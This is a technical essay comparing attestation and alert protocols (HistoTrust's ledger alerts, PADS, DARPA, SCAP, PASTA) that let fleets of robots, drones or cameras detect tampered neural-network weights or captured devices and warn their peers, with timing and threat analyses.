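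The transaction goes to the computers that maintain the ledger. The next signer puts it into a block when its turn comes and sends the block to the others. They run the contract, which emits an event. The software on robots B and C receives the event because both robots have subscribed to the contract.

Robot A doesn't need a list of its peers for this, which helps on a line where companies add and remove machines. A new robot only has to subscribe. A robot that was switched off during the alert can find the event by reading the blocks it missed, but it couldn't recover a message sent once over the radio.

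The alert's route out of robot A is more vulnerable than the check itself. Paulin, Hennebert and colleagues built the 2021 version of *HistoTrust* with OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for the protected area that relies on the ordinary operating system for network access. An attacker who controls the ordinary system cannot forge the signed alert or change its contents, but can keep it from leaving the robot. The attacker in the scenario changes the weights but may not have this much control. Against a stronger attacker, the peers would have to notice that robot A's regular attestations had stopped.

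### Where the seconds go

OwnYourAI reports that a robot detects the first flipped bit in 3.2 milliseconds and that its peers receive the alert in 2.4 to 7.4 seconds. Both figures come from the summary, which doesn't give the number of runs. If they are accurate, delivery takes about 750 to 2,300 times as long as detection.

The 3.2 milliseconds are presumably the time for one check. If a robot analyses one image per second and checks its model only then, a bit that flips just after a check can go unnoticed for almost a second. This delay does no harm as long as the robot makes no decisions before the next check.

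The time needed to compute a digest is proportional to the size of the model, so a small network for reading digits can be checked quickly. For a language model with a billion 8-bit weights, a processor that hashes 100 megabytes per second would need ten seconds per check. A robot running such a model could not repeat the check before every answer, and lighter checks that cover only some layers or some kinds of change would become more attractive.

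The delivery time has a fixed part and a variable part. Robot A has to sign and send the transaction, the computers have to run the contract and distribute the block, and the software on the other robots has to notice the event. Call the time for all this *c*. In addition, the alert has to wait for the next block. If blocks appear every *T* seconds and the attack can come at any moment, the wait *w* is anywhere between zero and *T*:

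delay = *c* + *w*, with 0 ≤ *w* ≤ *T*

The reported range is exactly five seconds wide, which would fit a five-second block interval plus a fixed delay of 2.4 seconds. OwnYourAI does not give the block interval, so this is an inference from the two end points. If it is right, an alert takes 4.9 seconds on average, and about half of that is spent waiting for a block.

The companies could then shorten the delay by changing a setting. Ethereum's documentation puts confirmation under proof of authority at less than a second in the best case. With one block per second and the same fixed part, alerts would arrive in 2.4 to 3.4 seconds. But the ledger would grow by 86,400 blocks a day instead of 17,280, and every computer that keeps a full copy would have to store them all, even the empty ones. Going below 2.4 seconds would require changes to the fixed part. Sending a block between computers in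 one factory should take a small fraction of a second, so the fixed part probably comes from the boards' processing or from how often their software checks for new events.

A larger fleet should add little to the delay, because the extra robots read the same block and the interval between blocks stays the same. Delays are more likely when many robots send alerts at once. Ethereum limits the computation in each block, which it measures in units called gas. If an alert uses 50,000 units and the block limit is 30 million, one block holds 600 alerts, enough for most factories. These are typical Ethereum figures rather than measurements from HistoTrust, and the timing experiments don't show how a few small boards would handle several hundred alerts at once.

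Using an alert as proof, rather than just as a warning, adds a further delay because two signers sometimes produce competing blocks and the network later discards one of them. A robot can take precautions as soon as it sees the first block, since an unnecessary precaution does little harm and a discarded alert will normally reappear in a later block. An auditor assigning blame should wait until a majority of signers has built on the block, which takes at least another ten seconds or so with five signers and five-second blocks.

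CEA-Leti has also looked for a way to let small devices maintain the ledger themselves. INSTN, the training institute of CEA-Leti's parent organisation, has advertised a doctoral project on a consensus protocol that would run on a secure embedded board and need little communication and computing power. Robots could then act as signers, so the alerts would no longer depend on a handful of company computers. However, anyone with physical access to a robot would also have physical access to a signer.

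### Does the warning arrive in time?

*Beyond Histotrust* compares the time needed to detect an attack and deliver the alert with the time the attack needs to affect the network's decisions, for both random and targeted bit flips. The attacked robot's check fails at the first wrong bit, so the robot can stop before the attacker has flipped enough bits to do harm, unless a single flip is enough and takes effect between the check and the calculation.

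The peers have less time. Suppose the attacker starts on robot B *d* seconds after starting on robot A, needs *n* flips to ruin the model, and can make one flip every τ seconds. Even the slowest alert reaches robot B before its model is ruined if

*d* + (*n* − 1)τ > 7.4 seconds

The attack that Breier and colleagues review takes 13 flips. If the attacker starts on both robots at the same moment, *d* is zero and the alert arrives in time only if the flips are more than 0.62 seconds apart. If robot B runs a 32-bit network that one well-chosen flip can ruin, the alert arrives too late unless the attacker waits at least 7.4 seconds before turning to robot B.

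An attacker who works through the network can send the same small messages to every robot at once, but one with an electromagnetic probe has to walk from robot to robot, which takes far longer than 7.4 seconds. The delays that OwnYourAI reports are therefore short enough to warn the other robots during a localised hardware attack, but may not be for the network attack in the paper's own scenario. Detection should work for both attacks, because the digest of the flash memory depends only on the stored bits, not on how someone changed them.

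The alert also has limited value in this prototype. Robot B runs the same check as robot A at every inference, so it will detect its own first flipped bit without a warning. Robot B benefits from an early warning only if it can respond in a way the check doesn't already cover, such as by refusing messages from the part of the network where the attack began or no longer relying on results that robot A's compromised software is still sending. The benefit would be larger in a fleet where some devices can run a full check only once an hour, because an alert could prompt them to check immediately.

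### The argument about central intrusion detection

Factories already use intrusion detection systems (IDSs), which usually watch network traffic and log files and report suspicious activity to the control system from which operators run the plant. *Beyond Histotrust* argues that a bit-flip attack can evade an IDS because the attacker only needs to inject very small messages repeatedly. OwnYourAI adds that these systems often look for the signatures of known attacks, which makes them less effective against small changes spread over many devices.

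Relying on a central control system alone can also cause problems after an attack is detected. An attacker could take over the system, its operators may be the only people who can see the logs, and someone with access to the logs can alter them. A company whose robot works on another company's production line then depends on that company to pass on the warning. A shared ledger gives the robots direct access to the alert and gives every company the same record of it.

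These two arguments support different changes. The check inside the robot catches the flipped bit, and the ledger only transports the result. A robot could just as well report the mismatch to the control system, and according to OwnYourAI's own comparison, the central route reaches the control system faster. An IDS misses small messages, which is a good reason to put a check in each robot but has little bearing on how the robot should send its warning.

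The ledger is more useful when several companies share a production line and none of them wants to trust another's server. If one company owns all the robots, most of this advantage disappears. The owner could keep the log on its own computers, and a signed message sent directly to each robot would probably arrive in a small fraction of a second. A robot could also use both methods, sending a direct message to alert the others quickly and a ledger transaction to record the alert.

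*Beyond Histotrust* concludes that a blockchain may be a relevant complement to a traditional IDS when attacks are distributed. That seems right, because the two observe different stages of an attack. An IDS can notice an intruder scanning the network or trying passwords before any weight has changed, and the digest check is there for when the intruder gets through unnoticed. The people in charge of the line also need this information. CEA-Leti's *Embedded artificial intelligence* (2024) gives the example of a manager who, when a chain of robots stops working, has to verify that nobody has hacked the robots and that their data and models are correct. The manager can do this through the ledger, using the same attestations that the other robots receive.

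### After the event arrives

OwnYourAI suggests that a warned robot could switch to a secure mode or hand its decisions to a human supervisor. The measured times end when the peers receive the alert, so they don't include the time to change modes. They also can't be used to work out how much damage the change prevents or how much production is lost to it. If a supervisor needs a minute to take over, it makes little difference whether the alert took two seconds or seven.

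False alerts will affect that cost too. A digest check reacts to routine updates, though not to noise. If the firm that trained robot A's network installs an improved version and forgets to replace the reference digest, robot A will report an attack at the next image, with a valid signature, to every subscriber on the line. The companies could reduce this risk by announcing each new reference on the ledger before installing the model, which would also let the other robots check that the update was official.

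An attacker who controls robot A's signing function could also send false alerts, and the contract cannot inspect robot A's memory to check them. If the other robots stop work at every alert, an attacker who controls one robot can halt the whole line. The others could instead respond to a single alert by checking their own models, which takes a few milliseconds, and stop only if a person decides they should or a second robot reports an attack. The ledger records which robot sent the false alert, so the companies can find the compromised robot and revoke its right to send more.

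## PADS: neighbours pass on a map of healthy and compromised devices

A robot that cannot reach the ledger's signers cannot warn even the robot beside it. *PADS* (Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to share the status of devices without a ledger. Each device checks itself and broadcasts a short map of which devices are healthy and which are compromised. Its neighbours merge that map with their own and broadcast the result, so every device gradually learns the state of all the others.

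PADS is designed for drones, driverless cars and other groups whose members keep moving. It is a protocol for collective attestation, which determines the state of many networked devices together. Earlier protocols mostly arranged the devices in a tree, with each device reporting to one parent. If a drone flies out of its parent's range, the reports from its whole branch are lost. In PADS, a device broadcasts to whichever neighbours it has at the moment. The operator can read the result from any device within reach, and healthy devices can use it to exclude compromised ones.

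PADS looks for altered software, and the tests involved no neural networks. But the check can cover any memory the manufacturer chooses, including the memory that holds a model's weights.

### The self-check and the map

All devices check themselves at the same moment. They calculate the time from a shared secret number, the seed, so malware cannot predict when the check will happen and restore the original software just beforehand. A circuit that the operating system can't interrupt starts the check. The protected part of the device then hashes the chosen memory and looks for the resulting digest in a stored list of approved digests. Since each device stores its own list, its neighbours don't need to know the approved digests. This would suit a fleet in which every device has a different version of the model, as with VeilNN.

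Each device keeps a map with two bits for every device in the fleet:

| Code | State of the device |
|---|---|
| 00 | Compromised: it took part and failed its check |
| 10 | Healthy: it took part and passed |
| 11 | Unknown: no result has arrived |

At first, a device fills in only its own entry and sets the others to 11. It then broadcasts the map at regular intervals, together with the time of the check, a timestamp and a message authentication code. This code is a short value that only someone with the right secret key can compute, and it no longer fits if anyone changes the message. A device that receives a map first verifies the code and the timestamp. It then updates its entry *x*ᵢ[*l*] for each device *l* by taking the lowest value among its own map and those of its current neighbours *N*ᵢ:

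new *x*ᵢ[*l*] = min *x*ⱼ[*l*], over all *j* in *N*ᵢ ∪ {*i*}

As binary numbers, 00, 10 and 11 stand for 0, 2 and 3. A known result therefore replaces "unknown", and "compromised" replaces "healthy". For these three codes, the minimum is the same as a bitwise AND, which gives 1 only where both bits are 1 and takes even a very simple processor almost no time. (The unused code 01 would spoil this, because 01 AND 10 gives 00, while the minimum is 01.)

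This procedure is called minimum consensus. It doesn't matter in which order the maps arrive or how often the same information is repeated, so the devices don't have to synchronise their broadcasts, and a lost message only causes a delay. Other ways of merging reports can lose information when the reports overlap. *Advanced Remote Attestation Protocols for Embedded Systems* (Kohnhäuser, 2019) describes SALAD, a protocol in which devices collect one another's proofs of health. Combining the proofs with XOR would save space, but equal values cancel out under XOR, so merging a combined proof for devices 1, 2 and 3 with one for devices 1, 2 and 4 would leave only the proofs for 3 and 4.

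The drawback of taking the minimum is that an entry can only go down, from unknown to healthy to compromised, until every device starts a new map at the next check.

### Four drones in a line

Suppose drones A, B, C and D fly in a line, and each can hear only the drones next to it. B has failed its check. The table shows each drone's map after every round of broadcasts, with entries in the order A, B, C, D.

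| Round | A's map | B's map | C's map | D's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 11 11 11 | 11 00 11 11 | 11 11 10 11 | 11 11 11 10 |
| 1 | 10 00 11 11 | 10 00 10 11 | 11 00 10 10 | 11 11 10 10 |
| 2 | 10 00 10 11 | 10 00 10 10 | 10 00 10 10 | 11 00 10 10 |
| 3 | 10 00 10 10 | 10 00 10 10 | 10 00 10 10 | 10 00 10 10 |

In round 1, C merges its map with those of B and D and learns that B is compromised and D is healthy. D learns about B in round 2, because information travels one link per round. After three rounds, one for each link between A and D, all four maps match. With a broadcast every 500 milliseconds, D learns about B after about one second.

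B helps to report its own failure. Its protected part produces the map and the authentication code, and the altered main software cannot change either without the neighbours detecting it. But if the main software controls the radio, it can stop the broadcasts. A's map then stays at 10 11 11 11, C's and D's stay at 11 11 10 10, and no other drone receives word that B failed. If the drones later change places and A comes within range of C, they can fill in the other entries in their maps, but B's remains unknown.

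A flat battery would leave the same entry, so the other drones have to decide how to treat an unknown neighbour. Ambrosin and colleagues suggest that a cautious operator could treat it as compromised. A later survey, *Collective Remote Attestation at the Internet of Things Scale* (Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues), describes a rule that treats a device as compromised only after several checks in a row have left it unknown.

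### Eight thousand moving devices

Ambrosin and colleagues simulated fleets of 128 to 8,196 devices moving along random paths. The smallest fleet moved within one square kilometre, and the area grew in proportion to the number of devices. With a radio range of 75 metres, a device would have had only about two others within reach. The network was therefore usually split into separate groups, and devices carried information between them as they moved. The simulation allowed 187 milliseconds for each self-check, and every device broadcast its map every 500 milliseconds.

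In the largest fleet, of 8,196 devices, it took less than 70 seconds on average for 95% of the devices to learn the state of 95% of the reachable ones, meaning those that took part at least once. This is fast for such a scattered fleet, but the target is lenient, because it would be met even if the same 5%, about 410 devices, were missing from every map. If the gaps are spread evenly, at least 90% of the fleet will know about any given compromised device. The compromised devices in the simulation took part like the rest, so the result doesn't cover devices that keep silent.

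Stationary devices in a well-connected network can finish much sooner. Ambrosin and colleagues also tested PADS on fixed tree-shaped networks with a broadcast every 100 milliseconds, and their survey reports a time of about two seconds for 16,000 devices. On these networks, PADS was faster than SANA, an earlier protocol whose signatures require more computation.

Each message contains two bits per device, 32 bits each for the time of the check and the timestamp, and a 160-bit authentication code, which makes 2*n* + 224 bits for *n* devices. For the largest moving fleet this comes to

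2 × 8,196 + 224 = 16,616 bits = 2,077 bytes

The simulated radios send frames of at most 127 bytes, so one map needs at least 17 frames, or 21 if addresses and other overhead take up 25 bytes of each frame. Since the authentication code covers the whole map, a recipient cannot use any of it until every frame has arrived. If one frame in a hundred is lost at random, about 19% of 21-frame messages fail.

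The messages also take up much of the radio channel's capacity. At 250 kilobits per second, sending 2,077 bytes takes 66 milliseconds, so seven devices within range of one another would nearly fill the channel by broadcasting twice a second. The simulated fleet was too thinly spread for this to happen often, but eight thousand devices in one warehouse would have to broadcast less often or send only the entries that have changed. Fleets of up to 296 devices don't have this problem because their map fits into a single frame, even with the overhead.

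In PADS, the wait for the next check can delay a peer alert by more than the 70 seconds, which start only at the check. If checks are ten minutes apart, an altered weight goes unnoticed for five minutes on average. Under the minimum rule, a device that also runs a lighter check at every inference, such as RADAR, could lower its own entry from 10 to 00 as soon as that check fails, and its neighbours would pass on the change like any other.

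The self-check adds little to the delay. At the speed Kohnhäuser measured on a small microcontroller, hashing a one-megabyte neural network would take about 1.25 seconds.

Membership is also less flexible in PADS than in the robots' ledger, where a new machine only has to subscribe. Each device has a fixed place in the map, and Ambrosin and colleagues defer support for devices joining or leaving after the initial set-up to future work.

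### One key for the whole fleet

In the version that Ambrosin and colleagues tested, all devices compute the authentication code with the same secret key, which is stored in protected memory that malware cannot read. The threat model excludes physical attackers, although localised hardware attacks usually come from someone with physical access to a device.

This matters most if the attacker extracts the key, because they can then write maps that every device in the fleet will accept. If a fault only damages the weights, the key stays safe, and the device will fail its next check and report 00 as intended.

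An attacker with the key could probably do the most damage by falsely reporting a healthy device as compromised. Suppose all four drones are healthy until an attacker captures D, extracts the key and broadcasts a map in which A's entry is 00. C takes the minimum of 10 and 00 and records A as compromised. B does the same one round later, and then A's own map changes too. A has passed its check, but repeatedly broadcasting 10 doesn't change anyone's map. The false entry stays until the next check, after which the attacker can send it again.

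The attacker can just as easily set every entry to 00. In a fleet of 128 devices, a single 60-byte message would start spreading a map that marks all of them as compromised, and this false map would spread as fast as a true alert. If healthy devices refuse to work with any device marked 00, the whole fleet stops. The owner cannot use the authentication code to trace the false map to its sender, because any device could have produced that code. On the robots' ledger, by contrast, each alert carries the signature of the robot that sent it.

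A false "healthy" entry has much less effect. If a neighbour's map already records B's failure as 00, a forged 10 cannot change it, because the minimum of the two values is still 00. Ambrosin and colleagues contrast this with *SEDA Scalable Embedded Device Attestation* (Asokan, Brasser and colleagues, 2015), a tree-based protocol in which one captured device in the right position can fake the report of the whole branch below it. They argue that in PADS an attacker would have to physically capture every device in a group to be sure of hiding the group.

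This goes too far, because the first report of B's failure has to come from B. The PADS threat model allows an attacker to block messages between devices. If the attacker silences B before its first broadcast and has the key from D, they can send out a map in which B's entry is 10. The other drones will then list B as healthy instead of unknown. One extracted key is enough for any number of silenced devices.

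The attacker would probably find the shared seed along with the key. They could then calculate the time of every future check and restore the original weights just before it, so the compromised devices would pass without the attacker having to forge anything.

In their survey, Ambrosin and colleagues call a single shared key a "potentially unsafe practice" and acknowledge that capturing one device could let an attacker fake valid responses for virtually all of them. *SeCA* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which presents a newer protocol with a similar two-bit map, also rates PADS as offering no protection against physical attacks.

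### A key for each device

Ambrosin and colleagues mention an alternative in which each device has its own private and public keys. Devices could use these to sign their messages or to agree on a separate secret key with each neighbour. The researchers chose the shared key for their tests because it is simpler and faster.

Separate keys for each pair of neighbours need little computation, but they prove only which neighbour sent a map, not where its entries came from. SeCA uses such keys and, like PADS, records a device as unhealthy if any of the maps it merges does. It defends against captured devices by counting regular heartbeats, and a device's count falls behind while an attacker has it offline. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that SeCA misses an attack shorter than the interval between two heartbeats. After such an attack, the captured device could presumably still report any other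 device as unhealthy, and its neighbours would pass on the report under their own valid keys.

To prevent this, each entry needs a proof made with the key of the device it describes, as in SALAD. A captured device can forge its own proof of health but not another device's, and it cannot report another device as compromised, because SALAD's reports list only healthy devices. These proofs make the message much longer. Even with each proof cut from 256 bits to 128, a report on 1,000 devices takes up 16,125 bytes, compared with 278 bytes in PADS. Kohnhäuser also proposes cutting each proof to 20 bits, which reduces the report to 2,625 bytes and still leaves an attacker only about a one in a million chance of guessing a particular proof.

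In simulations with these shorter reports, SALAD needed 10 to 20 minutes to cover 3,000 fast-moving devices. Comparing this with PADS's 70 seconds exaggerates how much separate keys slow the process. The two fleets were about equally dense, but Kohnhäuser's radios reached 50 metres instead of 75, and he measured the time until every device had the complete result. Reports on most devices were available in less than a third of that time.

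SALAD's proofs are also of limited use to peers, because only the operator has the keys to check them. A drone can verify that a report comes from its neighbour, but it has to trust the neighbour about the proofs of devices further away. A digital signature would solve this, since anyone with the signer's public key can check it. Citing figures from SEDA, Ambrosin and colleagues warn that creating a signature can take a thousand times as long as computing an authentication code. Later measurements suggest that the gap depends heavily on the hardware.

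| Hardware and source | Authentication code | Signature | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 MHz design, *SEDA* | 48 ms | 56,900 ms to create (estimate) | about 1,200 |
| 24 MHz design, *SEDA* | 0.3 ms | 347 ms to create | about 1,200 |
| 80 MHz microcontroller, Kohnhäuser | 0.23 ms | 51 ms to verify | about 220 |
| Raspberry Pi 3, Wang and colleagues | 3.9 ms | 8.7 ms to verify | about 2 |

The ratio is low on the Raspberry Pi partly because computing an authentication code takes longer there than on the much weaker microcontroller, presumably due to fixed software overhead. Even so, 9 milliseconds per signature is fast enough for a drone or a robot controller.

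Creating the signatures adds less overhead than passing them on and verifying them, because each device signs its result only once per check. With 40 bytes per signature, as in SEDA, a full set for 8,196 devices comes to 328 kilobytes, or more than ten seconds of radio time for each transmission. Kohnhäuser's microcontroller would need about seven minutes to verify them all. Devices could avoid most of this work by sending only new entries and verifying only those that report a compromised device, since a localised attack produces few such reports.

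Signed entries would stop an attacker from accusing healthy devices, but only the device itself could then report its own failure. An attacker who controls the protected part of B can have it sign "healthy" after every check. The other drones would then need evidence that doesn't come from B's own check, such as the time B spent off the network while the attacker was opening it.

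## SCAP: a missing heartbeat as the alert

An attacker who wants to take a camera apart in a laboratory first has to remove it from the network. Absence detection therefore has every device regularly send a signal, called a heartbeat, to prove that it is still present, and treats a missing heartbeat as a sign of capture. This method can also reveal an attacker who opens a device only to copy its weights.

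### DARPA: every device logs every other

*DARPA* (Ibrahim, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2016) combined absence detection with collective attestation. At fixed intervals, each device broadcasts a heartbeat containing its identity, the time and a signature. Its neighbours check the heartbeat, log it and pass it on until every device has it. A captured device leaves a gap in the others' logs. The attacker may later extract the device's key and produce the missing heartbeat, but the others will no longer accept it. The operator collects the logs at the next attestation, and a single intact device is enough to reveal the capture.

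The interval *t*_hb between heartbeats has to satisfy

*t*_hb + 2δ + *t*_tx < *T*_cap

where *T*_cap is the shortest time in which anyone can capture a device, δ is the largest difference between two devices' clocks, and *t*_tx is the longest time a message takes. If a capture takes at least ten minutes, clocks differ by up to one second and messages take up to 13 seconds, heartbeats must be less than 585 seconds apart. Ibrahim and colleagues also found a way around their own protocol. Malware on the intact devices could set their clocks back, so that they would accept a late heartbeat as punctual. Each device therefore needs a clock that its software can read but not change.

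DARPA requires a lot of traffic. With 1,000 devices, each device's heartbeat has to reach the other 999, so a round takes about a million deliveries. A simulated round of this size took about 13 seconds.

False alarms are a bigger problem, because a lost message leaves the same gap as a captured device. In the more efficient version of DARPA, each device keeps a single flag recording whether any other device was ever absent, and the operator receives one combined answer for the whole network. One lost heartbeat can therefore make the whole network suspect without showing which device to inspect. Ibrahim and colleagues accept this because their main aim was to detect every capture.

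### SCAP: a new secret in every period

In *Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks*, Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer (2017) replaced the many heartbeats with one. In their protocol, SCAP, one device, called the leader, issues a new random secret in each period. Each of the other devices only has to collect this secret from a neighbour, rather than prove its presence to the whole fleet. It needs the previous secret to get the new one.

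In period *t*, every device uses the current heartbeat *h*ₜ and collects the next one, *h*ₜ₊₁. It also shares a separate channel key *k*ᵢⱼ with each neighbour. Devices *i* and *j* combine the two into a session key:

*K* = *h*ₜ ⊕ *k*ᵢⱼ

The new heartbeat then spreads in four steps.

1. At the start of the period, the leader generates *h*ₜ₊₁ and announces to its neighbours that it has a new heartbeat.
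2. A neighbour encrypts a fixed value with *K* and sends the result as its request.
3. The leader decrypts the request. If this works, the neighbour must know *h*ₜ, and the leader sends it *h*ₜ₊₁, also encrypted with *K*.
4. The neighbour stores *h*ₜ₊₁ and announces it to its own neighbours, which request it in the same way.

The session key has to contain both the channel key and the heartbeat. A captured device still has its channel keys, so these alone would let it back in. Kohnhäuser explains in his thesis that the heartbeat alone would not be safe either. An attacker who had recorded the radio traffic could use an old heartbeat from a captured device to decrypt the next one, and then each later one up to the present.

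### One captured camera over three periods

Suppose cameras A, B, C and D stand in a row, and A is the leader. A period lasts five minutes, and an attacker needs at least ten minutes to open a camera. D collects *h*₂ at the start of period 1. In minute 1, an attacker switches D off and carries it away.

| Period | Minutes | Heartbeat in use | Heartbeat handed out | Heartbeats stored in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
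| 1 | 0–5 | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₁, *h*₂ |
| 2 | 5–10 | *h*₂ | *h*₃ | *h*₁, *h*₂ (D is offline) |
| 3 | 10–15 | *h*₃ | *h*₄ | *h*₁, *h*₂ (D returns in minute 11) |

In minute 11, the attacker, who now has all of D's keys, puts D back and makes it request *h*₄ from C. The request should be encrypted with *h*₃, which D never received, so C cannot decrypt it and sends nothing. Since a device needs each heartbeat to get the next, D cannot get any later heartbeat either, and it can no longer take part in any communication that the heartbeat protects.

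The attacker chose the best possible moment, just after D had collected the heartbeat for the next period. Because an attack can start at that point, a period may last at most half as long as the shortest attack. If periods lasted six minutes, period 2 would run until minute 12. D would return in minute 11 with *h*₂ still in use, and C would give it *h*₃. In DARPA, the interval can be almost as long as the attack, because no device holds a proof of presence for the next round.

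With the robots' ledger, the alert has to arrive before the attacker does. Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer's design has the advantage that no device has to send, believe or act on a warning. In the example, D loses its access in minute 10, before the attacker can have its keys.

But cutting off D doesn't make the other cameras vigilant. C stops answering D, while A and B may not detect anything. An attacker who has copied D's model can still try to fool the other three cameras, which don't need a heartbeat to analyse an image. To warn the others, C would have to report that D failed to collect *h*₃ in period 2. SCAP has no such message, though it would be a small addition.

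### What the operator can find out

To check the fleet, the operator sends a request to any device, and the devices pass it on using their session keys. Each device checks its own software, which could include the model's weights. If the check succeeds, the device computes a proof from the request's timestamp and a key it shares only with the operator. The devices combine these proofs as they pass them back to the operator. Since C never forwards the request to D, the final report contains no proof from D.

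The operator can ask whether every device is healthy, or which ones are. One intact device is enough to prevent a false "yes" to the first question, because the attacker would need its proof and it only answers requests protected by the current heartbeat. To identify the captured devices, more than half the fleet has to be intact. Captured devices still have the keys they share with the operator, so if the operator happens to contact one of them, the attacker can assemble a report from captured devices alone. In a fleet of ten, the operator rejects any report with fewer than five proofs, so four captured devices are too few. With six, the operator would accept the report and conclude that those six were healthy and the four intact devices were compromised.

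In a moving fleet, reports overlap, so SCAP cannot combine the proofs with XOR and uses two rows of bits instead. The first has *n* bits, one for each device, and shows which devices have answered. The second has *n* + *s* bits, and each device sets one of them, at a position computed from its secret key and the timestamp. Devices merge two reports with a bitwise OR, so repeated entries do no harm. With the recommended *s* = 128, a report on 4,000 devices takes up

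2 × 4,000 + 128 = 8,128 bits = 1,016 bytes

An attacker could guess a single position fairly easily, so the scheme relies on forcing them to guess at least 128. The security proof requires fewer than *n*/2 − 128 captured devices, which is 1,872 in a fleet of 4,000. The proof doesn't apply to fleets of 256 or fewer. Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer give results only for moving fleets of 100 devices or fewer, so their experiments show how quickly such reports spread but not that the reports are secure at that size. Kohnhäuser's thesis describes a revised protocol, SCAPI, which can use SALAD's longer individual proofs in moving fleets instead.

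### Half a million devices in two seconds

The number of messages per period grows with *n* in SCAP and with *n*² in DARPA. For 1,000 devices, SCAP needs 999 handovers of three short messages each, or about 3,000 messages, compared with a million in DARPA. Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer timed the operations on a small 80 MHz microcontroller and used these timings to simulate large stationary networks. A new heartbeat reached 500,000 devices in less than 1.7 seconds when each device passed it to two others, and in less than 2.3 seconds when each passed it to eight. The first round took up to 5.1 seconds because neighbours had to agree on their channel keys.

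In almost every arrangement, the yes-or-no attestation took less than two seconds, even for several million devices. Naming the healthy devices took 152 seconds for 500,000 devices, mainly because the report becomes so long. According to the paper's calculations, SCAP is 27 times as fast as DARPA with 2,000 devices and 3,800 times as fast with 500,000, though the second figure depends on projecting DARPA's published results to that size.

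These simulations favour SCAP because the devices form a tree with the leader at the top and no connection ever breaks. If each device has two branches, half a million devices are at most 18 steps from the leader. In a row of 1,000 cameras along a railway line, the last one is 999 steps away. At the same speed per step, the heartbeat would take about a minute and a half to reach it, still well within a five-minute period.

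### False alarms and the length of a period

Moving devices are harder to keep connected. Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer simulated devices that moved at random through one square kilometre at 5 to 15 metres per second, with a radio range of 50 metres and a period of five minutes. They measured the time until SCAP first classified a healthy device as captured. Kohnhäuser later repeated the test with SCAPI, including an extension that allows several leaders.

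| Protocol | Devices | Average time to the first false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| SCAP | 60 | 2.4 days |
| SCAP | 90 | 65 days |
| SCAPI with several leaders | 35 | 2.5 days |
| SCAPI with several leaders | 55 | 72.8 days |

The usual cause was a single device that met no other for a whole period. In 2.4 days, 60 devices have to collect a total of about 41,000 heartbeats, and only one attempt fails. But the device that fails is locked out until the operator gives it a current heartbeat, and the operator can't safely do that without first making sure nobody has opened it.

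An attacker could also cause a false alarm by jamming a healthy device's radio for a whole period. Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer leave such attacks aside because jamming cannot make a captured device look healthy. But if a fleet reacts to every missing heartbeat, an attacker could easily use jamming to remove good devices or keep the others on alert.

Longer periods reduce accidental false alarms but give the attacker more time. Kohnhäuser estimates that a three-second period would be long enough in the well-connected trees and would reveal any attack that takes a device offline for at least six seconds. But with a period that short, an ordinary restart after an update could lock a device out. A moving fleet needs longer periods because its devices take minutes to meet one another.

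Inaccurate clocks can cause false alarms too. In a simulation of SeCA by Wang and colleagues, the interval between heartbeats was 60 seconds and the clocks of five healthy devices were off by 90 seconds. SeCA soon reported all five as captured. A clock that gains two seconds a day would reach this large an error in 45 days if nothing corrected it.

### When the leader disappears

SCAP is partly centralized because it relies on a leader to issue each new heartbeat, though the leader doesn't judge reports or give orders. Without a new heartbeat, healthy devices would soon look captured, so SCAP reserves the last part of each period for an election. A device that hasn't received a heartbeat by then generates its own and announces it with its identity number. Each device adopts the heartbeat with the lowest identity number it has heard, and the device with the lowest number overall becomes the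 new leader. In the simulation with 60 moving devices, all of them agreed within two and a half minutes on average.

If the fleet splits into two groups that cannot reach each other, each group elects its own leader and continues with its own heartbeats. If the groups have no heartbeat in common when they reconnect, each will shut out the other. SCAPI's extension reduces this risk by letting devices store heartbeats from several leaders. Two neighbours can then communicate as long as they share at least one heartbeat, though a group that has been separated for too long still cannot rejoin.

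Kohnhäuser's later protocol, PASTA, has no leader. Devices regularly sign a joint statement, called a token, that lists which devices took part and when. If a device's last token is older than the time the shortest attack takes, the device counts as captured. Any device can check a token with the signers' public keys, so peers can find out that a device is absent without asking the operator.

PASTA can also reunite separated groups if the owner can estimate how many devices an attacker could open at once. Suppose an attack takes ten minutes and the attacker can work on two devices at a time. During a 30-minute separation, they can capture at most six. If a new token from the other group is signed by seven devices that were healthy before the split, at least one of them must still be intact. Intact devices sign only with others that they have found healthy, so the whole token is trustworthy.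 However, an attacker who can open more devices at once than the owner estimated could pass off captured devices as healthy.

### Attacks that leave the device running

All these protocols assume that a physical attack takes the device offline for a minimum time. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate several hours to weeks for attacks that involve opening the chip. But many attacks that can damage a neural network don't require this. The first row of the table uses their estimate, and the other rows follow from how each attack works.

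| Attack | Time offline | Does a missing heartbeat reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the chip to probe it or aim a laser at it | Hours to weeks | Yes |
| Rewriting the weights through a debug port | Possibly minutes | Reliably only if it takes at least two SCAP periods |
| Disturbing the voltage or clock | None, or the time needed to attach wires | Usually not |
| Electromagnetic pulse through the packaging | None | No |
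| Rowhammer or misuse of power management | None | No |
| Malicious circuit added during manufacture | None after delivery | No |

The protocols' designers know about this gap. Kohnhäuser counts fault injection among the attacks that need not open the chip, and says these are typically more dangerous because they are cheaper and quicker and leave no physical traces. But he excludes them from what his protocols must handle and expects each device to have its own protection. Ibrahim and colleagues also exclude attacks on a running device. They argue that someone reading keys from a device's power use or emissions would need bulky equipment that people would probably notice. That is plausible in an office, but less so in the unattended networks that DARPA is meant to protect.

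Some of these attacks could also undermine the heartbeat. If an attacker reads D's keys from its power use while D keeps running, they obtain the current heartbeat and the channel keys. They can impersonate D for as long as they keep obtaining each new heartbeat, and no device will report D absent.

The software check during attestation covers part of the gap. If an electromagnetic pulse changes D's stored weights, D still collects every heartbeat, but it will fail the check at the operator's next request and drop out of the report. The check won't detect the change if the attacker restores the weights first. *ERASMUS*, by Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, describes the same weakness for malware, which can enter and leave a device between two requested checks. A voltage disturbance that corrupts only one calculation would leave both D's heartbeat and its digest correct, so its neighbours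 could discover the fault only from a wrong answer.

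## Kill signals and the SAIS model: what is gained when neighbours become alert

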